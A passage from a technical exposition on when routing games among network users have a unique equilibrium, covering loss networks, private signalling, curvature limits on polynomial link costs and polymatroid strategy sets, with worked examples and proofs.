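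Each user's equilibrium flows are still unique when users have separate limits on how much they can send over a link. A user's marginal cost on a link can then be below λᵢ only if its flow there has reached the limit. In Step 2, we must show that the user's new flow is no higher than its old one. If the old flow was at the limit, the new flow cannot exceed it. Otherwise, the original argument applies.

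Rosen's 1965 paper gives a way to choose among the equilibria that a shared limit creates. At a *normalised equilibrium*, the extra multipliers must satisfy ρ₁μ₁ = ρ₂μ₂ for given weights ρ₁ and ρ₂. If the costs satisfy Rosen's uniqueness condition with these weights, the normalised equilibrium is unique. In the example, equal weights give 11 − 2a = 9 + 2a, so each user gets half of the first link. With unequal weights, the user with the larger weight gets more, and gets the whole link if that weight is at least 11/9 times the other. Every division is therefore a normalised equilibrium for some weights, so the method gives a single answer only after someone chooses the weights.

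El Azouzi and Altman studied routing with such side constraints in 2003 and applied the normalised equilibrium to pricing. In the example, when each user has half of the first link, both extra multipliers are 10. If the operator removes the limit and charges both users 10 per unit on that link, each user again sends half a unit over it. This is an ordinary game on parallel links, so the equilibrium is unique.

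### Lost traffic

Telephone networks and some data networks block a connection if there is no room for it. Users of such a *loss network* want to have as few connections blocked as possible. The 2002 paper *Non-Cooperative Routing in Loss Networks* considers both large users, such as service providers, and very large numbers of individual users. It shows that these games can have more than one equilibrium even on parallel links, and that link utilisation can differ between equilibria.

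One source of trouble is that connections can need different amounts of bandwidth. Suppose each of two identical links has two circuits. Narrow calls need one circuit, and wide calls need both. Let a and b be the loads of narrow and wide calls on a link, meaning the average numbers that would be in progress if nothing were blocked. Under the usual assumption of random arrivals, the probabilities that the link is empty, has one narrow call, has two narrow calls or has one wide call are in the proportions

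1 : a : a²/2 : b.

A narrow call gets through if the link is empty or has one narrow call, while a wide call gets through only if the link is empty. Suppose the two links together receive a load of 1 from each type of call, and each caller is an infinitesimal user who picks the link where their call is less likely to be blocked.

| Equilibrium | Narrow calls blocked | Wide calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
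| Both types split evenly | 29% | 53% |
| Narrow calls on one link, wide calls on the other | 20% | 50% |

When both types split evenly, the links are the same and nobody gains by switching. When each type uses a separate link, a narrow call that switched would face a 50% chance of being blocked instead of 20%, and a wide call 60% instead of 50%. So this is an equilibrium too, and everybody prefers it to the even split. On average, 0.82 circuits are busy on each link when the types split evenly, compared with 0.8 on one link and 1 on the other when they are separate.

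Step 2 fails here because the chance that a call is blocked depends on the mix of calls, not just on a single total. A narrow call is more likely to get through on a link with other narrow calls than on a link with an equal load of wide calls, because the narrow calls may leave a circuit free.

*Non-Cooperative Routing in Loss Networks* reports that some of the problems disappear if all connections need the same bandwidth. The blocking probability then strictly increases with the total load, so infinitesimal users have unique link totals by Wardrop's argument for parallel routes. The 1993 proof may still fail for large users, because blocking probabilities need not be convex. For example, the probability on a link with one circuit is f/(1 + f), the concave function for which extra traffic from other users can lower a user's marginal cost.

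Routes with several links create further difficulties in *A routing game in networks with lossy links* (Altman, Kuri and El-Azouzi, 2014). Traffic lost on one link never reaches the next, so a user's flow out of a node can depend on how congested the earlier links were. The loss rate of a route also isn't the sum of the loss rates of its links. Two links that each lose 10% of the traffic entering them lose 19% together, because only 90% of the traffic reaches the second link. The circulation arguments for general networks rely on conserved flow and additive costs, so they don't apply here.

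Some games with losses do have a unique equilibrium. In *Paradoxes in a Multi-criteria Routing Game*, Boukoftane, Altman and colleagues study users who minimise a weighted sum of delay and losses, and compute the unique equilibrium.

### Private information

Drivers often don't know about an accident or roadworks ahead, but the operator of a navigation service does. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) studies a planner who observes the state of the network and sends each driver a private message. The drivers are infinitesimal. They know the probability of each state and the planner's rule for sending messages, but not the state itself. Each driver uses their message to update the probabilities, then takes the route with the lowest expected delay. The flow is a *Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium* when no driver can lower their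 expected delay by switching routes. It specifies the link totals in every state, since the number of drivers who receive each message may differ between states.

Ambrogio and colleagues prove that this equilibrium flow is unique for every signalling rule, in any network, if delays strictly increase with traffic. The proof uses Beckmann's convex programme instead of the five steps for large users. Let Tₗ(θ, f) be the delay on link l in state θ, and let fₗ(θ) be the link's total in that state. The equilibria minimise the expected value of Beckmann's objective,

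E[ Σₗ ∫₀^fₗ(θ) Tₗ(θ, z) dz ].

For each message, the drivers' choices are the fractions who take each route. If a few more drivers with a given message take a route, the objective changes in proportion to that route's expected delay given the message. By the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, drivers with each message therefore use only the routes with the lowest expected delay given that message. As in Beckmann's programme, the objective is strictly convex in the link totals, so the totals are unique in every state that can occur.

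The choices behind these totals need not be unique. If the planner sends half of the drivers a red message and the other half a blue one, regardless of the state, the messages contain no information. The drivers on each link can then be those with red messages, those with blue messages or any mixture, as with the cars and vans.

Ambrogio and colleagues give an example with one unit of traffic on two links, where f is the traffic on a link. The first link has a delay of f + 2. The second has a delay of either f + 1.8 + x or f + 1.8 − x, with equal probability, where x is at most 0.8. If drivers don't know which delay applies, 40% take the first link and the average delay is 2.4. Telling all drivers which delay applies changes the flows but leaves the average delay at 2.4.

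Private messages can achieve a lower average delay. With x = 0.8, the planner can recommend the first link to 65% of drivers when the second is slow and to 25% when it is fast. A driver who is told to take the first link infers that the second is probably slow, and expects to save about 0.08 by following the advice. Drivers who are told to take the second link also do best to follow the advice. The average delay falls to 2.315, the lowest that any assignment of drivers could achieve. In this example, private messages can reach the lowest possible average whenever x is at least 0.6.

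Because the equilibrium flow is unique, each signalling rule leads to one average delay, and the planner can compare rules without guessing which equilibrium drivers will reach. The proof relies on the drivers being infinitesimal, because large users with private information would generally have no common objective to minimise.

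## 2002 to July 2026: how steep link costs may be

Most networks do not have one of the special shapes that guarantee a unique equilibrium, so the guarantee has to come from the link costs. If all users face the same straight-line costs with positive slopes, the equilibrium is unique in every network. The 2009 counterexample shows that there can be more than one equilibrium when the costs bend very sharply. Between 1993 and July 2026, researchers found the boundary between costs that guarantee uniqueness and costs that do not. It depends on how fast a cost's slope grows and on the number of users.

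### Two users and the eighth power

Orda and colleagues made a first estimate in 1993 by applying Rosen's link-by-link test to two users whose unit cost is a polynomial in the link's total flow. They reported that the test succeeds up to degree 7 and fails from degree 8.

To see what goes wrong at degree 8, let T(f) = f⁸, and suppose user 1 has 1 unit of flow on the link and user 2 has none. If user 1 reduces its flow at a rate of 1 while user 2 adds flow at a rate of 2, the total rises at a rate of 1. At f = 1, the slope T′ is 8 and the curvature T″ is 56.

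- User 1's marginal cost, T(f) + x₁·T′(f), rises by 8 because of the higher total, falls by 8 because of its lower own flow, and rises by 56 because the slope has become steeper. The net rate is 56.
- User 2's marginal cost rises by 8 because of the higher total and by 16 because of its higher own flow. The net rate is 24.

As with the queueing cost, user 1 sends less than before but has a higher marginal cost. Multiplying each rate by the user's change in flow and adding gives −56 + 2·24 = −8, but Rosen's condition requires a positive number.

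With T(f) = f⁷ the two rates are 42 and 21, and the sum is zero, so this function is a borderline case that fails the test. A polynomial of degree 7 with non-negative coefficients passes if it also has a linear term. The equilibrium is unique in both cases, but the proof for the borderline case came only in 2026.

### Polynomial costs for any number of users

Altman, Başar and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, extended the calculation to n users. Their unit costs have the form T(f) = a·f^p + b, where a, b and p are positive and can differ from link to link. The US Bureau of Public Roads introduced costs of this kind for road traffic, and traffic engineers usually set p to 4. Altman and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique in every network, for all sources, destinations and demands, if every p is below a certain limit.

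The paper prints this limit as (3n − 1)/(n − 1), and Shimkin's survey repeats it. The proof gives a higher one. It uses equal weights for all users and shows, by computing eigenvalues, that a link passes the test if

(n + 1 + p)² > n·(n − 1 + p²).

The last line of the proof rearranges this to

(p + 1)·((3n + 1) − (n − 1)p) > 0,

which holds whenever p is below (3n + 1)/(n − 1). The printed theorem is true, but it has a minus sign where its own proof has a plus. For two users the printed limit is 5 and the proof's limit is 7, which matches the 1993 finding. The difference matters for the usual road costs. With p = 4, the printed theorem covers only two users, while the proof covers up to four.

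Both limits fall towards 3 as the number of users grows and never go below it. Linear, quadratic and cubic costs therefore guarantee a unique equilibrium for any number of users.

Altman and colleagues also found that the equilibrium is efficient when all users share a source and a destination, every link has the same power p, and there are no constants b. Suppose each user splits its demand across the links in the same proportions as the flow that minimises the users' combined cost. A user i with a share σᵢ of the total demand then has marginal cost (1 + pσᵢ)·a·f^p on a link, while a single controller of all the traffic would have marginal cost (1 + p)·a·f^p. For each user, the two differ only by a factor that is the same on every link, so the controller's optimal flow is also an equilibrium for the users. Constants break this proportionality, as in the running example.

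### The exact condition

Polynomials are only one family of costs. In July 2026 Harks found a condition for general costs and proved that it cannot be relaxed. The theorem concerns a class of unit costs, meaning a set of functions from which the links' costs may come, and it makes four assumptions:

- Every T in the class is twice continuously differentiable and never decreases.
- f·T(f) is convex, so that each user's own problem is convex.
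- All users of a link face the same T.
- The class is closed under positive affine changes. If it contains T, it also contains αT + β for every α > 0 and every constant β, including negative ones.

Each user may choose from any closed, bounded and convex set of flows. This includes the feasible flows in any network, but also more unusual restrictions. Under these assumptions, every game with n users and costs from the class has exactly one Nash equilibrium if and only if every T in the class satisfies two conditions:

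1. f·T″(f) ≤ γₙ·T′(f) for every f ≥ 0, where γₙ = 2(n + 1)/(n − 1).
2. T(f) + f·T′(f) is strictly increasing.

The curvature bound in condition 1 caps the ratio f·T″/T′, which is roughly the percentage by which the slope rises when the link total rises by 1%. For two users the cap is 6, and the two-user counterexample of 2009 far exceeds it.

For T(f) = a·f^p + b, the ratio is p − 1 at every positive total, so condition 1 becomes p ≤ (3n + 1)/(n − 1). The 2002 proof has the same limit but requires p to be strictly below it.

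| Users | Largest f·T″/T′ | Largest power p | Limit printed in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 3.67 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Any number | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Harks's class excludes powers with exponents between 1 and 2 because their second derivative is infinite at zero. The 2002 theorem covers them.

Condition 2 concerns a user who is alone on a link, whose marginal cost is T(f) + f·T′(f). This could be constant between two flows a and b, and the simplest example is a constant unit cost. A user with demand a + b and two such links in parallel could then send any amount between a and b over the first link and the rest over the second, at the same total cost.

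### The worst case on a single link

The sufficiency proof looks for the most unfavourable change in flow on one link. Let hᵢ be the change in user i's flow xᵢ, and let H be the sum of these changes, which is the change in the total. User i's marginal cost then changes at the rate

T′·H + T′·hᵢ + xᵢ·T″·H.

Multiplying by hᵢ and adding over users gives the expression that Rosen's condition requires to be positive, with equal weights:

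Q = T′·(Σhᵢ² + H²) + T″·H·Σxᵢhᵢ.

The first part is never negative. If the cost is convex, only the second part can cause trouble, when users with a lot of flow reduce it while the total rises. Harks's key inequality limits the damage:

H·Σxᵢhᵢ ≥ −(f/γₙ)·(Σhᵢ² + H²).

If H is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, we can rescale the changes so that H = 1, because both sides grow with the square of the changes. Since the xᵢ are non-negative and add up to f, Σxᵢhᵢ is at least f times the smallest hᵢ. If the smallest hᵢ is not negative, the inequality clearly holds. If it is −r, with r > 0, the other n − 1 changes must add up to 1 + r. Their squares have the smallest sum when they are equal, so

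Σhᵢ² ≥ r² + (1 + r)²/(n − 1).

It remains to check that γₙ·r is at most Σhᵢ² + 1. Putting in the lower bound for Σhᵢ², the difference between the two is at least

r² + (1 + r)²/(n − 1) + 1 − γₙ·r = n(r − 1)²/(n − 1),

which is never negative.

For a convex cost, Q is therefore at least (T′ − f·T″/γₙ)·(Σhᵢ² + H²), and condition 1 makes the first factor nonnegative. Where T is concave, Q could be negative only if H·Σxᵢhᵢ were large and positive. But H·Σxᵢhᵢ is at most (f/2)·(Σhᵢ² + H²), because hᵢ·H is at most (hᵢ² + H²)/2. Q is then at least (T′ + f·T″/2)·(Σhᵢ² + H²), which is nonnegative because f·T(f) is convex.

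The key inequality is an equality when r = 1 and one user has all the flow on the link. That user cuts its flow by 1, and each of the others adds 2/(n − 1). In this case,

Q = γₙ·T′ − f·T″.

So condition 1 holds exactly when this worst case is not negative. With two users the changes are −1 and 2, as in the example with the eighth power. With three users they are −1, 1 and 1, and γ₃ = 4. At a total of 1, the fifth power gives 4·5 − 20 = 0 and the sixth gives 4·6 − 30 = −6.

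The limit falls as the number of users grows because the newcomers add 2 units in total, however many there are. Each user's marginal cost rises with its own flow, which helps keep Q positive, but this effect depends on the sum of the squares of the changes. One newcomer contributes 4 to that sum, two together contribute 2, and a very large number contribute almost nothing.

At the exact limit, Q can be zero, so uniqueness needs one more step. On the straight line between two different flows on a link, Q can be zero at a point only if one user has all the flow there and every other user's flow is increasing. Just before that point, the others would have had negative flow, so the point can only be an endpoint of the line. Condition 2 ensures that Q is positive somewhere in between, so the sum over the whole line is positive. This proves uniqueness for the seventh power with two users and the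 fifth power with three.

### Which costs satisfy the bound

A cost that satisfies f·T″ ≤ 2T′ is safe for any number of users. The conditions are linear in T, so sums and positive multiples of safe costs are also safe. Besides polynomials of degree at most three with non-negative coefficients, Harks lists several families, including log(1 + f), arctan(f) and (f + τ)^p for τ > 0 and 0 < p ≤ 3.

The list also includes f/(1 + f), the concave cost for which the 1993 proof for parallel links fails. The equilibrium is still unique in any network, including parallel links, where all links have costs of this kind.

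Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, arrived at the same limit of 2 for one large fleet that shares roads with infinitesimal drivers. They proved that if the fleet's flow multiplied by T″ stays below 2T′, the equilibrium changes continuously as the fleet's share of the traffic grows.

Link costs that satisfy the bound only up to some load still guarantee uniqueness if demand is low enough, because the sufficiency proof uses the bound only for totals that can occur. For the queueing cost 1/(C − f), the ratio f·T″/T′ is 2f/(C − f), which is at most γₙ as long as the total is at most (n + 1)/(2n) of capacity. This limit is three quarters of capacity for two users, as found earlier with Rosen's test, and two thirds for three users. It approaches one half as the number of users grows.

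With road costs of p = 4, the equilibrium is unique for up to five users. With six, uniqueness is guaranteed only for powers up to 3.8, and by the other half of the theorem, some network with fourth-power costs has more than one equilibrium.

### Three equilibria on a triangle

A small example shows how a steep cost produces several equilibria. Three towns lie at the corners of a triangle, with a narrow road along each side. Traffic in either direction slows everyone on the road, so the unit cost depends on both flows together, and the uniqueness results for networks of one-way links do not apply. Each of three users has 1 unit of traffic to send between a different pair of towns, and can split it between the direct road and the detour over the other two.

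Suppose every user sends a share θ by the detour. Each road then carries 1 − θ from its direct user and θ from each of the other two, a total of 1 + θ. When θ rises, the user with the most flow on a road reduces that flow, and the other two each increase theirs by the same amount. This is the worst case for three users, and it happens on all three roads at once.

Let T(f) = 0.85 + f⁶/6. The marginal cost is T + (1 − θ)T′ on the direct road and 2T + 2θT′ on the detour. The game has three equilibria in which all users choose the same share.

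| Share on the detour | Total on each road | Marginal cost, direct | Marginal cost, detour | Each user's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.017 | 2.033 | 1.017 |
| about 2.0% | 1.020 | 2.119 | 2.119 | 1.058 |
| about 8.3% | 1.083 | 2.485 | 2.485 | 1.212 |

All users are best off if nobody takes the detour. But in the third equilibrium, other users' detours have made each road busier and its cost steeper. A user who moved some traffic back to the direct road would slow down the 92% of its own traffic already there.

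With fifth-power costs, T(f) = κ + f⁵/5, this cannot happen for any constant κ. The detour's marginal cost minus the direct road's is κ + 3.2s⁵ − 4s⁴, where s = 1 + θ. The derivative of this difference, 16s³(s − 1), is positive whenever θ is positive, so the difference can reach zero only once. With sixth-power costs, the derivative is s⁴(19s − 20), which is negative until θ reaches 1/19, so the difference first falls and then rises.

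With sixth-power costs, there are three equilibria with equal shares only if the constant κ is between about 0.833 and 0.862. If κ is lower, the only such equilibrium has some traffic on the detour. If it is higher, all traffic goes direct. The curvature bound depends only on T′ and T″, but whether a flow is an equilibrium also depends on the level of T. The theorem therefore assumes closure under affine changes, because a class that contains a steep cost but not the right constants might still guarantee uniqueness.

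### Why a violation leads to a second equilibrium

A topological argument shows that every violation of the curvature bound produces a game with several equilibria. It assigns each equilibrium an *index* of 1 or −1. If users can adjust their flows in every feasible direction, the index is the sign of the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how marginal costs respond to these adjustments.

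On the triangle, an equilibrium has index 1 if the detour's marginal cost rises relative to the direct road's when all users raise θ together, and −1 if it falls. The middle equilibrium has index −1, so the detour's marginal cost is higher than the direct road's when θ is slightly below its equilibrium value, and lower when θ is slightly above it. As θ decreases further, the difference either reaches zero, which gives another equilibrium, or stays positive down to θ = 0, where going direct is then an equilibrium. The same argument applies as θ increases, so an equilibrium with index −1 always has another on each side. The three equilibria have indices 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1.

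This total follows from a theorem in *Generalized Poincaré-Hopf Theorem for Compact Nonsmooth Regions* (Simsek, Ozdaglar and Acemoglu, 2007). Under regularity conditions, the indices of all solutions add up to the Euler characteristic of the feasible region, a topological number that equals 1 for every nonempty convex set. The theorem covers solutions on the region's boundary, where equilibria lie when users leave some links unused.

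Harks uses a related tool, the *Brouwer degree*, which does not require the other equilibria to be regular. Subtracting the marginal costs from a flow x and taking the nearest feasible flow defines a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. This map can be deformed continuously into a constant map without any fixed point leaving the feasible set. The constant map has one fixed point, with index 1, and the degree does not change during the deformation, so the original map also has degree 1. If a game's only equilibrium had index −1, the degree would be −1, so a game with an equilibrium of index −1 must have at least one other equilibrium.

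Harks then constructs such an equilibrium from any cost that violates the bound at some total s. There are n users and n links, and each link carries total flow s. User i puts almost all of its flow on link i and a little on each of the others. Each user can adjust its flow only along a short line, removing (n − 1)/2 units from its own link for every unit it adds to each of the others. When all users make this adjustment together, the worst case occurs on every link. The constant β makes the starting flow an equilibrium. The Jacobian then has one negative eigenvalue, for the joint adjustment, and n − 1 positive ones, so its determinant is negative and the index is −1.

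A single game can fail Rosen's condition and still have a unique equilibrium, as the Kelly mechanism shows. But if even one cost in a class violates the bound at one total, some game with costs from that class has several equilibria. So no other choice of weights in Rosen's condition could give a better bound for all games.

### One-way networks

Harks proves that the same two conditions are necessary even for directed networks without cycles. Ordinary networks therefore do not allow steeper costs than the artificial strategy sets that consist of short lines.

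Because each user's demand is fixed, a user cannot take (n − 1)/2 units off one route and add a unit to each of n − 1 others. The construction therefore uses two copies of the n links, a left layer and a right layer. User i has a direct route over its own left link, another over its own right link, and routes that use the left and right copies of the same link one after the other. It can take (n − 1)/2 units off each direct route and add 1 unit to each of the n − 1 two-link routes through the other users' links. It then removes and adds the same total, n − 1 units, and the worst case again occurs on every link in both layers.

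At the constructed equilibrium, no user sends traffic over the two-link route through its own links, because the user's marginal cost there is strictly higher than on the other routes. The equilibrium is therefore on the boundary of the feasible set. Because this difference is strict, small changes do not lead any user to switch to that route, and the equilibrium's index depends only on the routes in use. The index is −1, so the network has a second equilibrium.

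The layers also need connecting links. Harks first gives these links zero cost, then replaces the zero with a tiny multiple of the same steep cost, shifted by a constant so that the equilibrium does not change. Some of the constants are negative, and a negative cost would make little sense for a road or data line. Negative costs can be removed by giving every node a number ψ and adding ψ(v) − ψ(u) to the cost of each link from u to v. Along a route, the numbers of the intermediate nodes cancel, so all of a user's routes change in cost by the same amount and the user's choice stays the same. In a network without cycles, the nodes can be ordered so that every link leads to a later node. If ψ grows fast enough along this order, all costs become positive.

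For three users, this gives a one-way network with positive sixth-degree polynomial costs and more than one equilibrium. Six is the lowest degree that allows this when the costs are non-constant polynomials with non-negative coefficients. For two users the lowest degree is eight, so a second equilibrium can occur with cost curves that bend much less sharply than those in the 2009 counterexample.

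### The same bound for adjustment over time

The curvature bound also determines whether the adjustment process that Harks analysed always converges. In this process, users steadily move towards the split that is cheapest at current marginal costs. Without the quadratic penalty, condition 1 ensures that the process approaches the set of Nash equilibria from every starting point.

With the penalty, condition 1 ensures that the process has a single resting point and always approaches it. For classes closed under affine changes, the bound is also necessary: if a class violates it, some game in the class has a resting point from which users drift away after the slightest disturbance. In a three-user example with sixth-power costs, small deviations in the worst direction initially grow exponentially at a rate of 71/9, or about 7.9, per unit of time.

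The triangle behaves similarly without the penalty. If all three users start with slightly more than 2% of their traffic on the detour, the detour has the lower marginal cost for each of them, so they send more over it. If they start with slightly less, they return to the direct roads.

### Where steeper costs are harmless

A cost outside the class leads to several equilibria in some game, but not in every game. Identical users have a unique equilibrium in any network, however steep the costs. So do users on parallel links, if the costs are strictly increasing and convex.

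Rosen's condition can still fail on parallel links. Suppose two links have costs f⁸ and αf, plus constants, and the first carries 1 unit, all from user 1. As in the first example, let user 1 move flow off the first link and user 2 move twice as much onto it. The first link contributes −8 to Rosen's sum. The opposite changes on the second link contribute 6α, so the sum is negative if α is less than 4/3. The 1993 theorem still guarantees a unique equilibrium.

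The index gives part of the explanation. Harks shows that at a flow where every user uses every parallel link, the determinant splits into factors that depend only on the links' values of T′ and of

(n + 1)·T′ + f·T″.

The second expression is the derivative of n·T + f·T′, the sum used in Lee and Cohen's theorem. It is positive for every increasing, convex cost and does not depend on how users divide the traffic on a link. The case where one user has almost all the traffic, which causes difficulty in other networks, is therefore no worse than any other. All equilibria of this kind have index 1. When some users avoid some links, the determinant no longer splits in this way, and uniqueness depends on the 1993 proof.

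The curvature bound does not carry over to user-specific costs, because even linear costs can then fail Rosen's test with equal weights. For example, user 1's cost on a link might have slope 100 and user 2's slope 1. If user 1 reduces its flow by 1 and user 2 increases its flow by 2.5, the total rises by 1.5. User 1's marginal cost then rises by 100·(1.5 − 1) = 50 and user 2's by 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. Rosen's sum is −50 + 2.5·4 = −40, and the test fails because the sum is negative.

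The bound on how steep link costs may be makes it possible to allow every convex strategy set. Harks's November 2026 theorem has no such bound and applies to polymatroid strategy sets, which include parallel links.

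## 2014 to November 2026: uniqueness beyond networks of paths

Some users divide their demand over something other than routes. A retailer may spread its stock over warehouses, and a broadcaster may need a set of cables that connects all its studios. Such a user puts a load xᵢₗ on each *resource* l. Its cost there is still its own load times the unit cost at the total load fₗ, and only the divisions it may choose from are different. Harks, Klimm and Peis introduced a version in 2014 in which users allocate whole units. Harks and Timmermans then asked when the equilibrium is unique if users can split their demand freely.

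### Limits on every subset of resources

Let ρ(S) be the most that a user may put on all the resources in a set S together. The user's demand is its limit for the set of all resources, and it must allocate the whole demand. These limits define a *polymatroid base polytope* if the empty set has limit zero, adding a resource never lowers a limit, and ρ is *submodular*:

ρ(S) + ρ(T) ≥ ρ(S ∪ T) + ρ(S ∩ T)

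for any two sets S and T. In other words, adding a resource to a large set raises its limit by no more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one.

In the simplest case, parallel links, every non-empty set has the limit d, so the flows only have to be non-negative and add up to d. Other limits restrict the flows further. Suppose, for example, that a retailer has 5 units of stock for three warehouses a, b and c, and its vans can take only 3 units to a and b combined. The sets {a}, {b} and {a, b} then have limit 3, and every set that contains c has limit 5. The retailer must put at least 2 units in c, so it may choose loads of 1, 2 and 2, or put everything in c.

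Each limit applies to one user's own load. A cap on the combined load of all users can produce many equilibria, as the hard limit on a shared link did.

*Matroids* give another family of examples. A matroid is a finite set together with a collection of subsets called *bases*. If A and B are bases, any element of A that is not in B can be replaced by some element of B that is not in A to give another basis. All bases therefore have the same size. The spanning trees of a connected graph, which are the smallest sets of edges that connect all its nodes, are the bases of a matroid. In a triangle, any two of the three edges form a spanning tree.

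A user can divide its traffic over the bases, and the traffic on a basis loads every element in it. On the triangle, 1 unit of traffic produces loads that add up to 2, with at most 1 on any edge, and every such combination of loads is possible. In general, the limit ρ(S) is the amount of traffic times the largest number of elements of S that any basis contains.

Suppose two broadcasters each have 1 unit of traffic on this triangle, and the edges have unit costs f, f and f + 1.5. At equilibrium, each broadcaster puts 5/6 on each of the first two edges and 1/3 on the third, and its marginal cost is 2.5 on every edge. Each broadcaster sends 2/3 of its traffic over the tree that avoids the third edge and 1/6 over each of the other two trees.

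With limits, a user's marginal costs need not be equal across the links it uses. In the running example with demands of 1 and 4, suppose user 2 may send at most 2 units over the first link. It then sends 2 over each link, while user 1 still sends everything over the first. User 2's marginal cost is 6 on the first link and 10 on the second. It would like to move flow to the first link, but the limit prevents this, so a single multiplier no longer describes its choice.

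### Exchanges between two resources

In a short proof for parallel links, Harks finds a user who could move flow from one link to another in the first equilibrium and make the opposite move in the second. Harks and Timmermans looked for polymatroids with enough exchanges of this kind. In a *bidirectional flow polymatroid*, exchanges between pairs of resources can account for the whole difference between any two allocations, with each exchange feasible at one allocation and its reverse feasible at the other.

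Their proof of uniqueness compares an old and a new equilibrium. If the total load on some resources has risen, some user has increased its combined load on those resources. This user's exchanges must carry the increase elsewhere, so they contain a chain from a resource s, where both the user's load and the total have risen, to a resource t, where the user's load has fallen and the total has not risen. Along the chain, the equilibrium conditions order the user's marginal costs at s and t as they would on two parallel links, which gives the same contradiction as in Harks's short proof. If the totals are the same in both equilibria but some user's loads differ, the same argument applies to that user.

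This covers every *base-orderable* matroid. In such a matroid, we can pair the elements of any two bases so that swapping the two elements of any one pair between the bases gives two bases again. The class includes matroids in which any k elements form a basis, and those whose bases are the sets of warehouses that can serve a given list of areas, with one warehouse for each area. It also includes the spanning trees of any graph that does not have K₄, the graph with four nodes and an edge between every pair, as a minor. K₄ itself has two spanning trees whose edges cannot be paired in this way.

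### Several equilibria without a matroid

Harks and Timmermans also showed that uniqueness can fail outside matroids. If there are at least three users, each with a collection of sets to choose from, and none of these collections is a matroid, then one can choose the demands, the costs and the way the users' resources overlap so that the game has several equilibria.

The construction uses the triangle again, but with routes instead of trees. Each of three users sends 1 unit between a different pair of corners, either along the direct edge or over the other two edges. The user with direct edge a has the options {a} and {b, c}, which cannot both be bases of a matroid because they have different sizes. A user's unit cost is f³ on its own direct edge and 1 + f on the other two.

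| | Total on each edge | Marginal cost, direct | Marginal cost, detour | Each user's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody goes direct | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |
| Everybody takes the detour | 2 | 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 |

Both are equilibria. Any collection that is not a matroid contains a similar choice, in which a user restricted to certain resources must use either a or both b and c. Suitable costs can make this the only choice that matters, and three such users can then share the triangle's edges.

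It is essential that the routes in the triangle overlap, with one user's direct edge being part of the others' detours. If all users instead share one source and destination and choose between a direct link a and the same detour through links b and c, they are effectively on parallel links, so their equilibrium is unique even though {a} and {b, c} do not form a matroid.

These results left uniqueness open for matroids that are not base-orderable, such as the spanning trees of K₄, and more generally for all polymatroids without enough two-way exchanges between pairs of resources.

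### A unique equilibrium on every polymatroid

Harks closed this gap in November 2026 by showing that the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if each user's set of allocations is a polymatroid base polytope and the unit costs are strictly increasing, convex and continuously differentiable. Users may have different limits and different costs on the same resource, and the costs may be arbitrarily steep.

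The key lemma concerns two allocations of one user, an old one and a new one. Let F be a set of resources on which the user has less in total than before. The lemma provides a list h of changes, not all zero, with these properties:

- The user can add a small multiple of h to its new allocation, and can subtract one from its old allocation, without breaking any limit.
- Where h is positive, the resource is in F and the user's load on it has fallen.
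- Where h is negative, the resource is outside F and the user's load on it has risen.

Now suppose there are two equilibria with different totals. Let F be the set of resources whose totals fell from the old equilibrium to the new one. The users' combined load on F has fallen, so at least one user has less on F than before. The lemma gives a direction h for this user. Moving along h cannot lower its cost at the new equilibrium, and moving against h cannot lower its cost at the old one. With m for the user's old marginal costs and m′ for its new ones, this means

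Σₗ m′ₗhₗ ≥ 0 and Σₗ mₗhₗ ≤ 0.

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives Σₗ (m′ₗ − mₗ)·hₗ ≥ 0. Where h is positive, the user's load and the total load have both fallen, so the marginal cost has fallen. Where h is negative, the user's load has risen and the total load has not fallen, so the marginal cost has risen. Every non-zero term of the sum is therefore negative, which contradicts the inequality.

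The totals must then be equal. If some user's loads still differ, let F be the resources on which that user's load has fallen, and apply the lemma again. With equal totals, the marginal cost on each resource changes by

m′ₗ − mₗ = (x′ₗ − xₗ)·Tₗ′(fₗ),

where x and x′ are the user's old and new loads and T is its unit cost. The slope is positive on every resource where h is not zero, because somebody uses that resource. Each term is again negative, so the two equilibria coincide.

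### Comparison with the proof of 1993

Both proofs begin from the fact that demands are fixed, and both reach a contradiction by comparing marginal costs. They organise the comparison differently.

| Step | Parallel links, 1993 | Polymatroids, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Equilibrium condition | A user has the same marginal cost, its multiplier, on all the links it uses | No small feasible change lowers the user's cost |
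| 2. One user, one resource | Infer the change in own flow from the changes in multiplier and total | Infer the change in marginal cost from the changes in own load and total |
| 3. Different totals | Sort users by whether their multipliers rose, then add up flows | Find one user who has less on F, then use h |
| 4. Multipliers | Show that each user's multiplier is the same in both equilibria | No counterpart |
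| 5. Equal totals | Equal totals and multipliers leave only one possible flow | Use h for a user whose loads differ |

Orda and colleagues could use multipliers because a user on parallel links can always move flow from a link it uses to any other. With subset limits, the user cannot always do this, as the running example with a limit of 2 shows. The 2026 proof replaces the multiplier with a specific change the user could make. On parallel links without limits, this change involves only two links, and the argument becomes Harks's short version of the 1993 proof.

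The direction h also serves the same purpose as an agreeing cycle. A general network may not have such a cycle, but the lemma guarantees that a suitable direction exists in a polymatroid.

The comparison of marginal costs uses only two properties of the product of own load and T, the monotonicity properties from 1993. The proof therefore also works for the wider family of costs in the 1993 theorem, as long as they are finite.

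A change of units extends the theorem to users whose traffic takes up different amounts of room. If a lorry counts as two cars in the total, we can measure each user's load by the room it occupies. Harks notes that this only multiplies the user's limits and objective by constants, so the equilibrium is still unique.

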